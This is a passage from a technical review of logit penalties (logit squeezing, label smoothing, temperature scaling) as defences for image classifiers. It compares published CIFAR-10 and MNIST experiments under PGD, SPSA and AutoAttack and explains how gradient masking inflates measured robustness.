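Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) looked at the logits in more detail in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, some normally and some on ten-step PGD images, and attacked them with the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. The normally trained networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. After 40 passes through the training images, the adversarially trained networks had 74.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% robust accuracy.

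The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits on average than the ordinary networks, and much smaller logit gaps. Many of their gaps were close to zero and few exceeded five. Yet within an adversarially trained network, the images with the largest gaps were the most likely to survive an attack. In the ordinary networks, no image survived, however large its gap.

The linear estimate is consistent with both findings. An adversarially trained network has much smaller gradients than an ordinary one, so it can be more robust even though its logit gaps are smaller. Within a single network, gradients may vary less from image to image than logit gaps do, in which case an image with a larger gap is safer. A penalty that narrows all of a network's gaps without reducing its gradients would therefore leave individual images less protected.

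The small logits were also temporary. Late in a run of 200 passes, the adversarially trained networks' logits on the training images had grown large and looked much like those of an ordinary network, but the networks remained robust. The gaps stayed small only on the test images. This counts against the idea that small logits on training images make a network robust, and those are the logits that a penalty acts on directly.

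#### Copying the logits of a robust network

Seguin and colleagues also tried to transfer robustness through the logits alone. They trained a student network to reproduce the logits that an adversarially trained teacher network produced on clean images. They then altered the target logits in several ways to see which of their features mattered.

| Target logits for the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
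|---|---|---|
| The robust teacher's logits, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The teacher's top logit kept in place, the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The top logit moved to the correct class where the teacher was wrong, the others shuffled | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust teacher's logit values, in the class order of an ordinary network | 87.9% | 0.0% |

A student can evidently learn some robustness from targets alone, without training on perturbed images. But the sizes of the logits don't carry the information it needs. Seguin and colleagues kept the robust teacher's ten values for each image but rearranged them to match an ordinary network's ranking of the classes. The targets had the same norm and gap, but the student had no robustness.

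The targets with corrected mistakes resemble label smoothing in that the correct class always has the highest logit and the order of the other classes carries no information about the image. Unlike label smoothing, they also give each image its own level of confidence, yet robust accuracy was only 0.1%. The teacher had been wrong on about 19.6% of the training images, and most of what the student learned from the top logit alone seems to have come from those mistakes. A student needed the top seven logits in their proper places to get within 1% of the unaltered student's robustness.

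Adversarially trained and ordinary networks also differ in which images they classify confidently. When Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence, 11.8% had very different ranks in the two kinds of network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. A penalty with the same strength for every image cannot reproduce these differences.

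Seguin and colleagues conclude that simple logit regularizers are unlikely to produce robust networks. Their experiments support this fairly well, at least for CIFAR-10 and the one architecture the students used. The experiments do not rule out that a penalty could improve a training method that already supplies the right class order and confidence, such as adversarial training.

### Finite logits and the Lipschitz constant

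Kanai and colleagues make a more theoretical case for small logits, based on the Lipschitz constant. A function from images to logits has Lipschitz constant $C$ if moving the image by a distance $D$ never changes any logit by more than $CD$. Both logits in a gap could move by $C\varepsilon$ in opposite directions, so an attacker with budget ε can close a gap $g$ by at most $2C\varepsilon$. The label cannot change while

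$$\varepsilon<\frac{g}{2C}$$

For example, with a gap of 4 and $C = 50$, no perturbation smaller than 0.04 can change the label. Unlike the linear estimate, this is a guarantee, because $C$ limits the slope everywhere, not just at the clean image.

Kanai and colleagues prove that a network that fully minimized plain cross-entropy would have no finite Lipschitz constant. The optimal logit for "cat" is minus infinity on a picture of a dog but not on a picture of a cat. With pixels between 0 and 1, the two pictures are at most a distance of 1 apart, so the logit would change by an infinite amount over a finite distance. Logit squeezing and label smoothing both remove this obstacle by making the optimal logits finite.

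Finite logits are therefore necessary for a finite Lipschitz constant, but they do not guarantee a small one. For example, a network's "cat" logit could be 5 for every training picture of a cat and drop to −5 within a distance of 0.001. No logit would exceed 5 in magnitude, but the Lipschitz constant would be at least 10,000.

The theorem also describes an optimum that training never reaches, so the practical question is how large $C$ is compared with the gap in a trained network. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that infinite logits do not immediately make a network vulnerable, because the gaps are infinite too.

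A smaller target gap does not improve the best possible guarantee. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are a distance $D$ apart and training gives both the same target gap $g$. The "cat" logit must fall by $g$ between the two pictures, so $C$ is at least $g/D$. The formula for the guarantee then gives at most $D/2$, whatever $g$ is. The penalty allows a smaller $C$, but it reduces the gap by the same factor.

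#### Small logits from a bounded function

Kanai and colleagues' second theorem shows how a network can have small logits without any of the expected benefit. Suppose the network applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to one between −1 and 1, to its final scores, then multiplies the results by a fixed γ to get the logits. With γ at 1, no gap between logits can exceed 2, which is smaller than the best gap of 3.1 under a fairly strong squeezing penalty. But tanh always rises with its input, so cross-entropy still pushes the scores before tanh towards infinity. At the optimum, those scores have no finite Lipschitz constant even though the logits are bounded.

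Kanai and colleagues checked this with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using eight settings each for logit squeezing, label smoothing and tanh. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD, allowing perturbations of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was almost zero whenever the average logit norm exceeded about seven, and it varied below that level. A norm of seven corresponds to a gap of about 7.4 between the highest logit and the others, if the other nine are equal and all ten sum to zero. Networks with tanh had small logits but were still vulnerable when the inputs to tanh were large, and the researchers conclude that merely scaling the logits does not help.

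These experiments are consistent with the rescaling argument. But accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the results don't show whether squeezing and smoothing made the networks more robust at small norms or only made PGD less effective.

Kanai and colleagues also tried to measure the Lipschitz constant indirectly. They calculated the most that each convolutional layer can amplify the largest entry of a perturbation. The average was 19.6 for an ordinary network and lower for networks trained with squeezing or smoothing, even though neither penalty acts on the weights directly. This is some evidence that logit penalties affect the whole network and not just its final layer.

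Lower amplification was only loosely related to robustness, though. Adversarial training without a penalty reduced the layers' average amplification only from 19.6 to 17.1, but raised accuracy under a ten-step SPSA attack from 0.3% to 56.6%. A network trained on clean images with Kanai and colleagues' bounded output function had a much lower average, 11.2, but its accuracy under the same attack was only 23.4%. The product of the layers' figures is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, which may be far lower. Kanai and colleagues call it an open question why small logits can improve robustness.

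### Logit clustering and Fisher's discriminant

Beck and colleagues have proved which linear classifier a logit penalty produces. In the two-class case, the logit is $z=S^\top x$, where $S$ is the weight vector. They flip the sign of the examples in one class, so a positive logit always means a correct prediction. The loss for each example mixes cross-entropy with a convex penalty on $z$, and is smallest at a single finite logit, $z^*$.

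Their theorem says that, under either of two conditions, the best weight vector points in the direction

$$S\propto\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where μ is the mean of the sign-adjusted examples and Σ is their covariance. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that looks for the direction in which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. The theorem holds if the data are Gaussian, for any convex loss with a single minimum. It also holds for other data if the loss is exactly quadratic and there are more examples than input features.

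In the Gaussian case, the logits are Gaussian too, so the average loss depends only on their mean and standard deviation. Because the loss is convex, a wider spread around the same mean never lowers the average loss. Lengthening $S$ multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on the direction of $S$. Training therefore picks the direction in which the logits cluster most tightly relative to their mean, and a length that puts the cluster near $z^*$. Without a penalty, gradient descent on separable data instead maximizes the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples.

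The theorem concerns generalization, meaning accuracy on new examples from the same source. Beck and colleagues do not analyse adversarial perturbations, but their result can be applied to them. In a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation has size exactly $z/\|S\|_1$, which does not depend on the length of $S$. If the data are Gaussian, the theorem gives $S$ the same direction for every penalty and every strength above zero, so a stronger penalty shrinks the logits but leaves the smallest successful perturbation of each example unchanged. Adding a penalty where there was none can change the direction, but Fisher's criterion does not include $\|S\|_1$, so the change could make the classifier either easier or harder to fool.

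In Beck and colleagues' model, one direction of the input carries the class signal and the directions at right angles to it contain only random noise. They also show that, with a penalty and more examples than features, the best classifier's accuracy does not depend on how strong that noise is. This is limited evidence of adversarial robustness, because the noise is present in both the training and the test data and a separate classifier is fitted at each noise level.

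The proof suggests that such a classifier could become easier to attack when the noise at right angles to the signal weakens. If that noise becomes ten times weaker, the optimal weights in those directions become ten times larger, and the logits stay the same. Suppose the weight on the signal is 1, the absolute values of the other weights sum to 4, and a typical example has a logit of 1. An attacker needs a perturbation of 1/5, or 0.2, to change the label. After the noise weakens, the other weights sum to 40 and the attacker needs only 1/41, or about 0.024, although accuracy on unperturbed examples has not changed.

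## When the penalty hinders the attack instead of protecting the model

A CIFAR-10 model trained with label smoothing alone kept 41.7% accuracy under Summers and Dinneen's ten-step attack, but only 7.2% when they ran the same attack for 1,000 steps. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing did no better once other researchers tuned the attack. Adversarial images existed for nearly all the test pictures, and the penalties had mostly made them harder to find.

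### Label smoothing under longer attacks

Summers and Dinneen attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 6.1% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
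| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 8.9% | 45.4% |

The adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps, while the smoothed network lost most of its accuracy. On the smoothed network, the 20-step attack could reach the adversarial images but moved in unhelpful directions. Each step moved a pixel by 0.0078, so ten steps could cover 0.078, more than the 0.06 from one edge of the budget to the other.

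SPSA, a gradient-free attack, cut accuracy to 8.9%, while twenty-step PGD, which uses gradients, cut it only to 34.4%. This gap is also a sign of gradient masking.

With a label-smoothing strength of only 0.01, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 6.1% to 38.3%, even though the target for the true class was still 0.99. Accuracy under PGD rose gradually as the strength increased. Summers and Dinneen say they cannot explain the jump. FGSM uses only the gradient at the unperturbed image, so a change in the loss surface close to that image might be enough to defeat it. Summers and Dinneen also mention an earlier ImageNet experiment in which a little label smoothing made the network about 1% less robust.

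On other datasets, even the short attack succeeded. Under ten-step PGD, networks trained with label smoothing kept 0.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on SVHN, and twenty steps reduced this to 0.2% and 1.3%. Summers and Dinneen were struck by the difference between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Most of that difference disappears once the CIFAR-10 attack runs for 1,000 steps, so the datasets seem to differ mainly in how many steps PGD needs to succeed.

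### Squeezing and clean logit pairing under a tuned attack

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the penalties that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained new ones with the same recipe. The recipe adds random noise to the training images, so the results apply to each penalty combined with noise.

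The evaluation used 1,000 random test images per dataset and had three stages:

1. Run PGD with its usual settings. On MNIST these were 40 steps of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale.
2. Search a grid of step sizes and step counts for a stronger attack. On MNIST this led to 200 steps of 50, a huge step for a budget of 76.5.
3. Repeat the stronger attack from many random starting points, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and keep the most harmful result for each image.

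The MNIST budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale equals the usual 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. The CIFAR-10 budget is 16/255, twice the usual one, so even adversarial training does badly there.

| Network | Usual PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts | SPSA, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
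| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing appears much more robust than adversarial training under the usual attack, but less robust under the strongest one. Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.8% with squeezing and from 12.2% to 0.7% with clean pairing, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary network. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that neither penalty gives actual robustness, though they criticize adversarial logit pairing less harshly.

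Their strongest MNIST attack takes 10,000 runs of 200 steps, or two million gradient computations per image. AutoAttack takes far less computation. Croce and Hein give each of its gradient-based runs 100 steps, for a total of 1,900 steps per image, plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack. An evaluator who must rely on brute-force restarts will usually stop too early and report an accuracy that is too high.

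### Local maxima and the choice of starting point

PGD gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss, a perturbed image from which every small change lowers the loss. If the network still classifies that image correctly, the run has failed, even though another image within the perturbation budget may have a higher loss. When the loss has many local maxima, where a run ends depends largely on where it starts.

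Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images along two random directions and found many local maxima for networks trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing. These plots are only suggestive, because each shows a single plane through a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Their restarts are better evidence. For a clean-paired MNIST network, they recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on each of several images. They marked a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30, as the threshold above which an attack has certainly succeeded, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and another of the ten classes must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high.

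Suppose one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial image. A single run will almost certainly fail, but a thousand runs will find one with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, about 63%, and 10,000 runs will almost always find one. On the squeezed MNIST network, extra restarts lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%, breaking about 87% of the images that had survived the first tuned run.

#### What breaks a label-smoothed network

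Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) investigated label smoothing in a similar way in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a large network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing strength of 0.9, using the convention that spreads the removed probability evenly over all ten classes, including the true one. The targets are then 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the true class's logit is 0.75 above the rest. The logits they measured ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, a spread close to that predicted gap.

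They chose 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The budget was 8/255.

| Attack | Starts | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 1 | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, loss on the logit gap | 1 | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, a different rival class at each start | 18 | 25.02% | 50.34% |
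| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Output diversified initialization (ODI) | 20 | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Fu and colleagues' attack got weaker when they went from ten to twenty steps, the opposite of what Summers and Dinneen saw. This is probably because Fu and colleagues halved the step size when they doubled the number of steps, while Summers and Dinneen kept it fixed. Small steps lead the attack to the nearest peak of the loss, which larger steps can jump past. AutoAttack's version of PGD begins with steps of twice the perturbation budget and shrinks them only when progress stalls. With a single start, it brought accuracy down to 6.86%.

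In its first steps, ODI pushes the logits in random proportions so that each search begins from an image with unusual outputs. It then runs ordinary PGD. With 20 starts, it succeeded on almost every image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the starting point matters most, the step size next and the loss function least. Their comparison doesn't fully support that ranking, because the attacks also differ in their number of starts.

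A further experiment better isolates the effect of the starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed budget during the search. Fu and colleagues measured the perturbation's size by its Euclidean length. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search started from the original image, but 8.49% when it started from a completely black image. For the adversarially trained network, the same change in starting point shifted accuracy by about one percentage point.

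Goibert and Dohmatob report, by contrast, that label smoothing generally improves robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards a linear estimate of the nearest class boundary) and BIM (a many-step FGSM). All four attacks rely on gradients, and at least FGSM and BIM start from the unperturbed image. The reported gains are therefore consistent with what Fu and colleagues saw before they changed the starting point, and provide little evidence about whether adversarial images exist.

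### How local maxima differ from vanishing gradients

Very large logits also defeat PGD, by making the gradient vanish. In penalized networks the gradient doesn't vanish. It contains the factor $1-p$ on the true class's logit, where $p$ is the true class's probability. That factor is 0.81 at the targets used by Fu and colleagues, and 0.28 at the squeezing optimum with a gap of 3.1. The attack therefore has a usable gradient, but following it leads to the wrong peak.

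Dividing the logits by a constant can restore a vanished gradient, but it does not remove local maxima. With two classes, for example, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is the correct class's logit minus the other logit and $T$ is the positive divisor. The loss rises whenever $g$ falls, so changing $T$ does not move its local maxima to different images.

The same distinction appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. That 2024 evaluation contrasts saturated softmax outputs, which produce zero gradients, with the "spiky" loss surface of the defence it tested. Part of the spikiness came from random preprocessing, but a significant local minimum remained after the evaluators switched the randomness off. (They plotted a loss that the attacker lowers, so minima took the place of maxima.)

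Logit penalties fit poorly into Athalye and colleagues' classification, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) summarizes as shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A network trained with logit squeezing has no random components and no steps that block differentiation, and its gradients need not vanish.

#### A recent case with large logits

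Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report what is probably another case of vanishing gradients. They divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training on clean images, then removed the division for testing and attacks. At a temperature of 100, a 50-layer network kept 94.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, close to its clean accuracy of 95.05%. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget of 8/255, it kept 37.32%. The network trained at a temperature of 1 kept 0% under PGD and 19.19% under Carlini–Wagner.

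Xuan and colleagues argue that the attack gradients are sound because the attacks run at a temperature of 1, but this is doubtful. To reach a gap of 5 after division by 100, a network needs a raw gap of 500. At a temperature of 1, without that division, $1-p$ is about $10^{-216}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. They do not describe their result this way, but this rounding would explain why PGD with cross-entropy does so much worse than an attack that works directly on the logits. They claim better robustness only against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label.

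An attack with an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero, so testing with one can expose a failed attack, although it doesn't show why the attack failed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marked ballots, ran this test on a 20-layer network. One many-step attack using cross-entropy still left accuracy at 16%, which the paper attributes to gradient masking.

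### Why surviving SPSA is weak evidence

SPSA with one start left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, although its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients, but it still climbs step by step from one starting point and can stop at a local maximum, as PGD can.

The network's accuracy was lower under SPSA (54.1%) than under the usual PGD (70.6%), so an evaluator could have inferred that the gradients were masked. But even the SPSA figure overstated the network's robustness more than tenfold.

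*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a related failure that is even harder to detect. An attacker can change a label by lowering the true class's logit or raising another class's, and the gradient of the gap between the two logits combines both changes. If the true logit has a much larger gradient, it determines the attack's direction, even when following the other logit's gradient alone would lead to an adversarial image. Label smoothing makes this imbalance more likely because it gives all the wrong classes the same target, which Ma and colleagues think flattens the gradients of those classes' logits.

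The margin decomposition attack follows one of the two logits for the first 20 steps, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then attacks the gap between them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images with a smoothing strength of 0.5 had 48.09% accuracy under FGSM and 10.86% under PGD, but 0.00% under margin decomposition.

Random restarts did little against this kind of masking. One adversarially trained network that also used softened labels kept 72.48% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 70.70% under PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each. The margin decomposition attack reduced its accuracy to 45.07%. Yet SPSA fooled the network on only 24.8% of images, no more than PGD did, and the other standard signs of masking were also absent. A network can therefore pass all these tests even when its measured accuracy greatly overstates its robustness.

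Fu and colleagues consider imbalanced gradients too broad an explanation for label smoothing, but admit they have not found the cause themselves. Their best attack, ODI, does not show whether they are right, because it changes more than the starting point. Ma and colleagues point out that its random weights on the logits also change the balance between the gradients. Both mechanisms may be at work in the same network.

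### Attack losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy has a weakness at small logits as well as at large ones. An attack that follows its gradient pushes each rival's logit up in proportion to that rival's probability. The earlier picture of a cat had logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", so the attack pushes "dog" up about seven times as strongly as "truck". If a network gives the same picture logits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, its prediction is the same, but the attack pushes "dog" up only 1.2 times as strongly as "truck". The push is then divided between two rivals, although only one has to overtake "cat" for the attack to succeed, and with nine rivals it is divided further.

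The gap between the true logit and the strongest rival avoids this, because it concerns one rival at a time. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, however, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence. AutoAttack uses a version aimed at a chosen class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

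Here $\pi_1,\pi_3,\pi_4$ are the classes with the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The loss becomes positive when the target overtakes the true class. The untargeted version divides by the largest logit minus the third largest, but the targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target were the third-ranked class, the untargeted denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did.

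If the cat picture also has a fourth class, "ship", with a logit of −2, the denominator becomes $4-\tfrac12(0-2)=5$. The loss is then −0.4 for the target "dog" and −0.8 for "truck". Dividing all four logits by ten changes neither loss.

This version of the loss was the most reliable part of AutoAttack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation of defended networks without random components, PGD with the targeted ratio was always less than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. The cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind, on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted ratio. AutoAttack remains a common test, used for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

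For label smoothing, though, changing the loss is not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues gained less than one point by replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap in twenty-step PGD, and AutoAttack's cross-entropy version broke most of the images without using the ratio. A scale-free loss can still have local maxima. Part of the targeted attack's advantage probably comes from searching nine different surfaces, one for each target.

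### Transfer attacks and what they are worth

Label smoothing did best against images made on another network. Summers and Dinneen made ten-step PGD images on five kinds of source network and tested them on separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. The smoothed network's lowest accuracy against any source was 66.7%, compared with 55.7% for the adversarially trained network and 26.8% for an ordinary one. When they made the images with 1,000 steps on another smoothed network, accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8%.

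They suggest that label smoothing resists transfer for the same reason it resists short white-box attacks, by making the search harder. This can't explain the 66.7%, which comes from images made on an ordinary network. The attacker never searches the smoothed network's loss surface in that case, so masking there has no effect. The two networks must have differed in which perturbations fool them. Masking can matter when the source is also smoothed, and the longer search did help there, but an attacker can choose a better source.

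The smoothed network's advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where its lowest accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 31.7% for an ordinary network. Fu and colleagues got a far worse result on CIFAR-10. PGD images made using an ordinary network reduced their smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while their adversarially trained network kept 85.15%.

The two CIFAR-10 experiments used almost equal budgets (0.030 and 0.031), so the budgets cannot explain the gap between 66.7% and 8.15%. The architectures differed, and the smoothing strengths may have too, since Summers and Dinneen do not state theirs for this test. Whatever the cause, label smoothing does not reliably produce the 66.7% result.

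Even the favourable figures apply only to an attacker without access to the defended network. An attacker with a copy of the network can run white-box attacks, which reduced accuracy to 7.2% in Summers and Dinneen's experiment and to 0.15% in Fu and colleagues'. An attacker who can submit images and read the output scores can run SPSA, which reduced accuracy to 8.9%.

SPSA needs at least 1.6 million queries per image with Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST settings (8,192 samples per step for 200 steps), and a service that limits queries would notice or block that many. Square Attack, which gradient masking does not affect, needs only 5,000 queries in AutoAttack, but neither Summers and Dinneen nor Fu and colleagues tried it on a smoothed network. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that instead, which *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*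 (2024) describes as an easy way to break defences that mask their gradients.

Fu and colleagues still recommend label smoothing when a low level of defence is needed quickly, since it requires almost nothing extra and keeps clean accuracy high. That is hard to accept given their own transfer result, because the attack that left 8.15% accuracy required only an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images, with no copy of the defended network and no queries to it.

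## Logit penalties with noisy or mixed training images

A logit penalty applies only to a network's logits on the training images, and adversarial images lie a short distance away from those. Adding random noise to the training images extends the penalty to this surrounding region. Shafahi and colleagues found that a penalty and noise together gave far higher robust accuracy than either alone, and on CIFAR-10 the combination beat adversarial training under moderate attacks. It is unclear how much of that gain is real, because the networks that Mosbach and colleagues broke had also trained on noisy images.

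### Why noise might help

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues used a σ of 20 to 40 on the 0–255 scale, with a perturbation budget of 8. At a σ of 30, the noise changes about 79% of pixel values by more than this budget allows the attacker to change them.

Even so, the noise does much less damage than an attack, because its random changes mostly cancel out. An attacker with a budget of 8 could move the earlier linear score, with its 3,072 weights, by 0.96, while noise with a σ of 30 typically moves it by about 0.065. A network can therefore classify noisy images well and still be easy to attack.

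A short calculation suggests what the penalty adds. Noise η changes the logit gap $g$ by about $\eta^\top\nabla g$, which has variance $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|_2^2$. If the rival logits are equal and move together, the average cross-entropy over the noise is roughly

$$L(g)+\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true class. The second term penalizes steep gradients, but a network trained with plain cross-entropy can escape it by widening the logit gap until $p$ is nearly 1. With ten classes and a gap of 10, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0004. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 holds $p$ near 0.9, which keeps the factor at 0.09, about 220 times as large. Squared logit squeezing penalizes the gradients directly, because the average of $z^2$ over the noise is about $z^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla z\|_2^2$.

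This approximation assumes weak noise, so it is only a rough guide to these experiments, but it agrees with most of what Shafahi and colleagues measured on MNIST. Noise alone mainly widened the logit gap and reduced the gradient gap only slightly. Noise with label smoothing greatly reduced the gradient gap, because the gradients became smaller and better aligned. Noise with logit squeezing also shrank the gradients, but it widened the logit gap too, which the approximation does not explain.

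#### What noise can do in a linear classifier

Goibert and Dohmatob give an exact answer for a simple case with two classes. Feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, with independent Gaussian variation of standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has robust accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2w_j^2}}\right)$$

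where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The most robust weights are proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The most robust classifier ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the attacker's budget, since the attacker can reverse the sign of that mean. The most accurate classifier on clean data gives feature $j$ a weight of $\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$. Training with added noise of standard deviation $\tau$ changes this weight to $\mu_j/(\sigma_j^2+\tau^2)$, which reduces the weight on features that were useful only because they varied so little, but never to zero.

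Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a hundred weak features each have mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1, and the budget is 0.1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean data | 100% | 0% |
| Trained with noise, τ = 0.5 | 98% | 38% |
| Most robust | 84% | 82% |

In this model, training with noise recovers part of the possible robustness without a logit penalty. Beck and colleagues' theorem implies that adding one would not change the direction of the weights. Because the two classes overlap, plain cross-entropy cannot avoid the effect of the noise by widening the logit gap on every example. A deep network can do this, and Shafahi and colleagues' noise-trained MNIST networks classified over 99.9% of their training images correctly.

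### Results on MNIST

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, neither noisy training images nor a logit penalty gave much protection alone, but together they did well against PGD with 40 steps. For the transfer attack, Shafahi and colleagues computed the adversarial images on an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2, no noise | 99.36% | 0.00% | 29.33% |
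| Noise alone, σ = 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2, σ = 0.5 | 99.20% | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Squeezing, β = 2, σ = 0.5 | 99.21% | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Against transferred images, the penalties gave practically no protection beyond what training with noise already provided. They helped only when the attacker used the network's own gradients, and gradient masking can inflate the measured robustness in that setting.

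Accuracy under PGD depended heavily on the amount of noise. With α at 0.2, it was 15.59% at a σ of 0.1 and 55.50% at 0.2, peaked at about 77% for a σ of 0.4 to 0.5, then fell to 66.34% at 0.7. Longer training also raised accuracy, from 60.70% after 100,000 updates to 83.60% after two million with α at 0.95 and σ at 0.3. The latter was still almost ten points below adversarial training.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that training with either penalty and noise left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the second-to-last layer practically inactive, as adversarial training did. They suggest that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore features that an attacker could exploit, but the similar number of inactive neurons does not show that the penalized networks ignore the same features.

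### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with very strong penalties. They attacked it using twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, once on cross-entropy and once on a loss computed directly from the logits.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
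| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 40 | 86.12% | 55.11% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The squeezed networks beat the adversarially trained one in every column. The case for smoothing is much weaker, because changing the loss used in the evaluation changed the last smoothed network's accuracy by more than 27 points, compared with about one point for the adversarially trained network. With cross-entropy alone, that smoothed network would have ranked slightly above the adversarially trained one.

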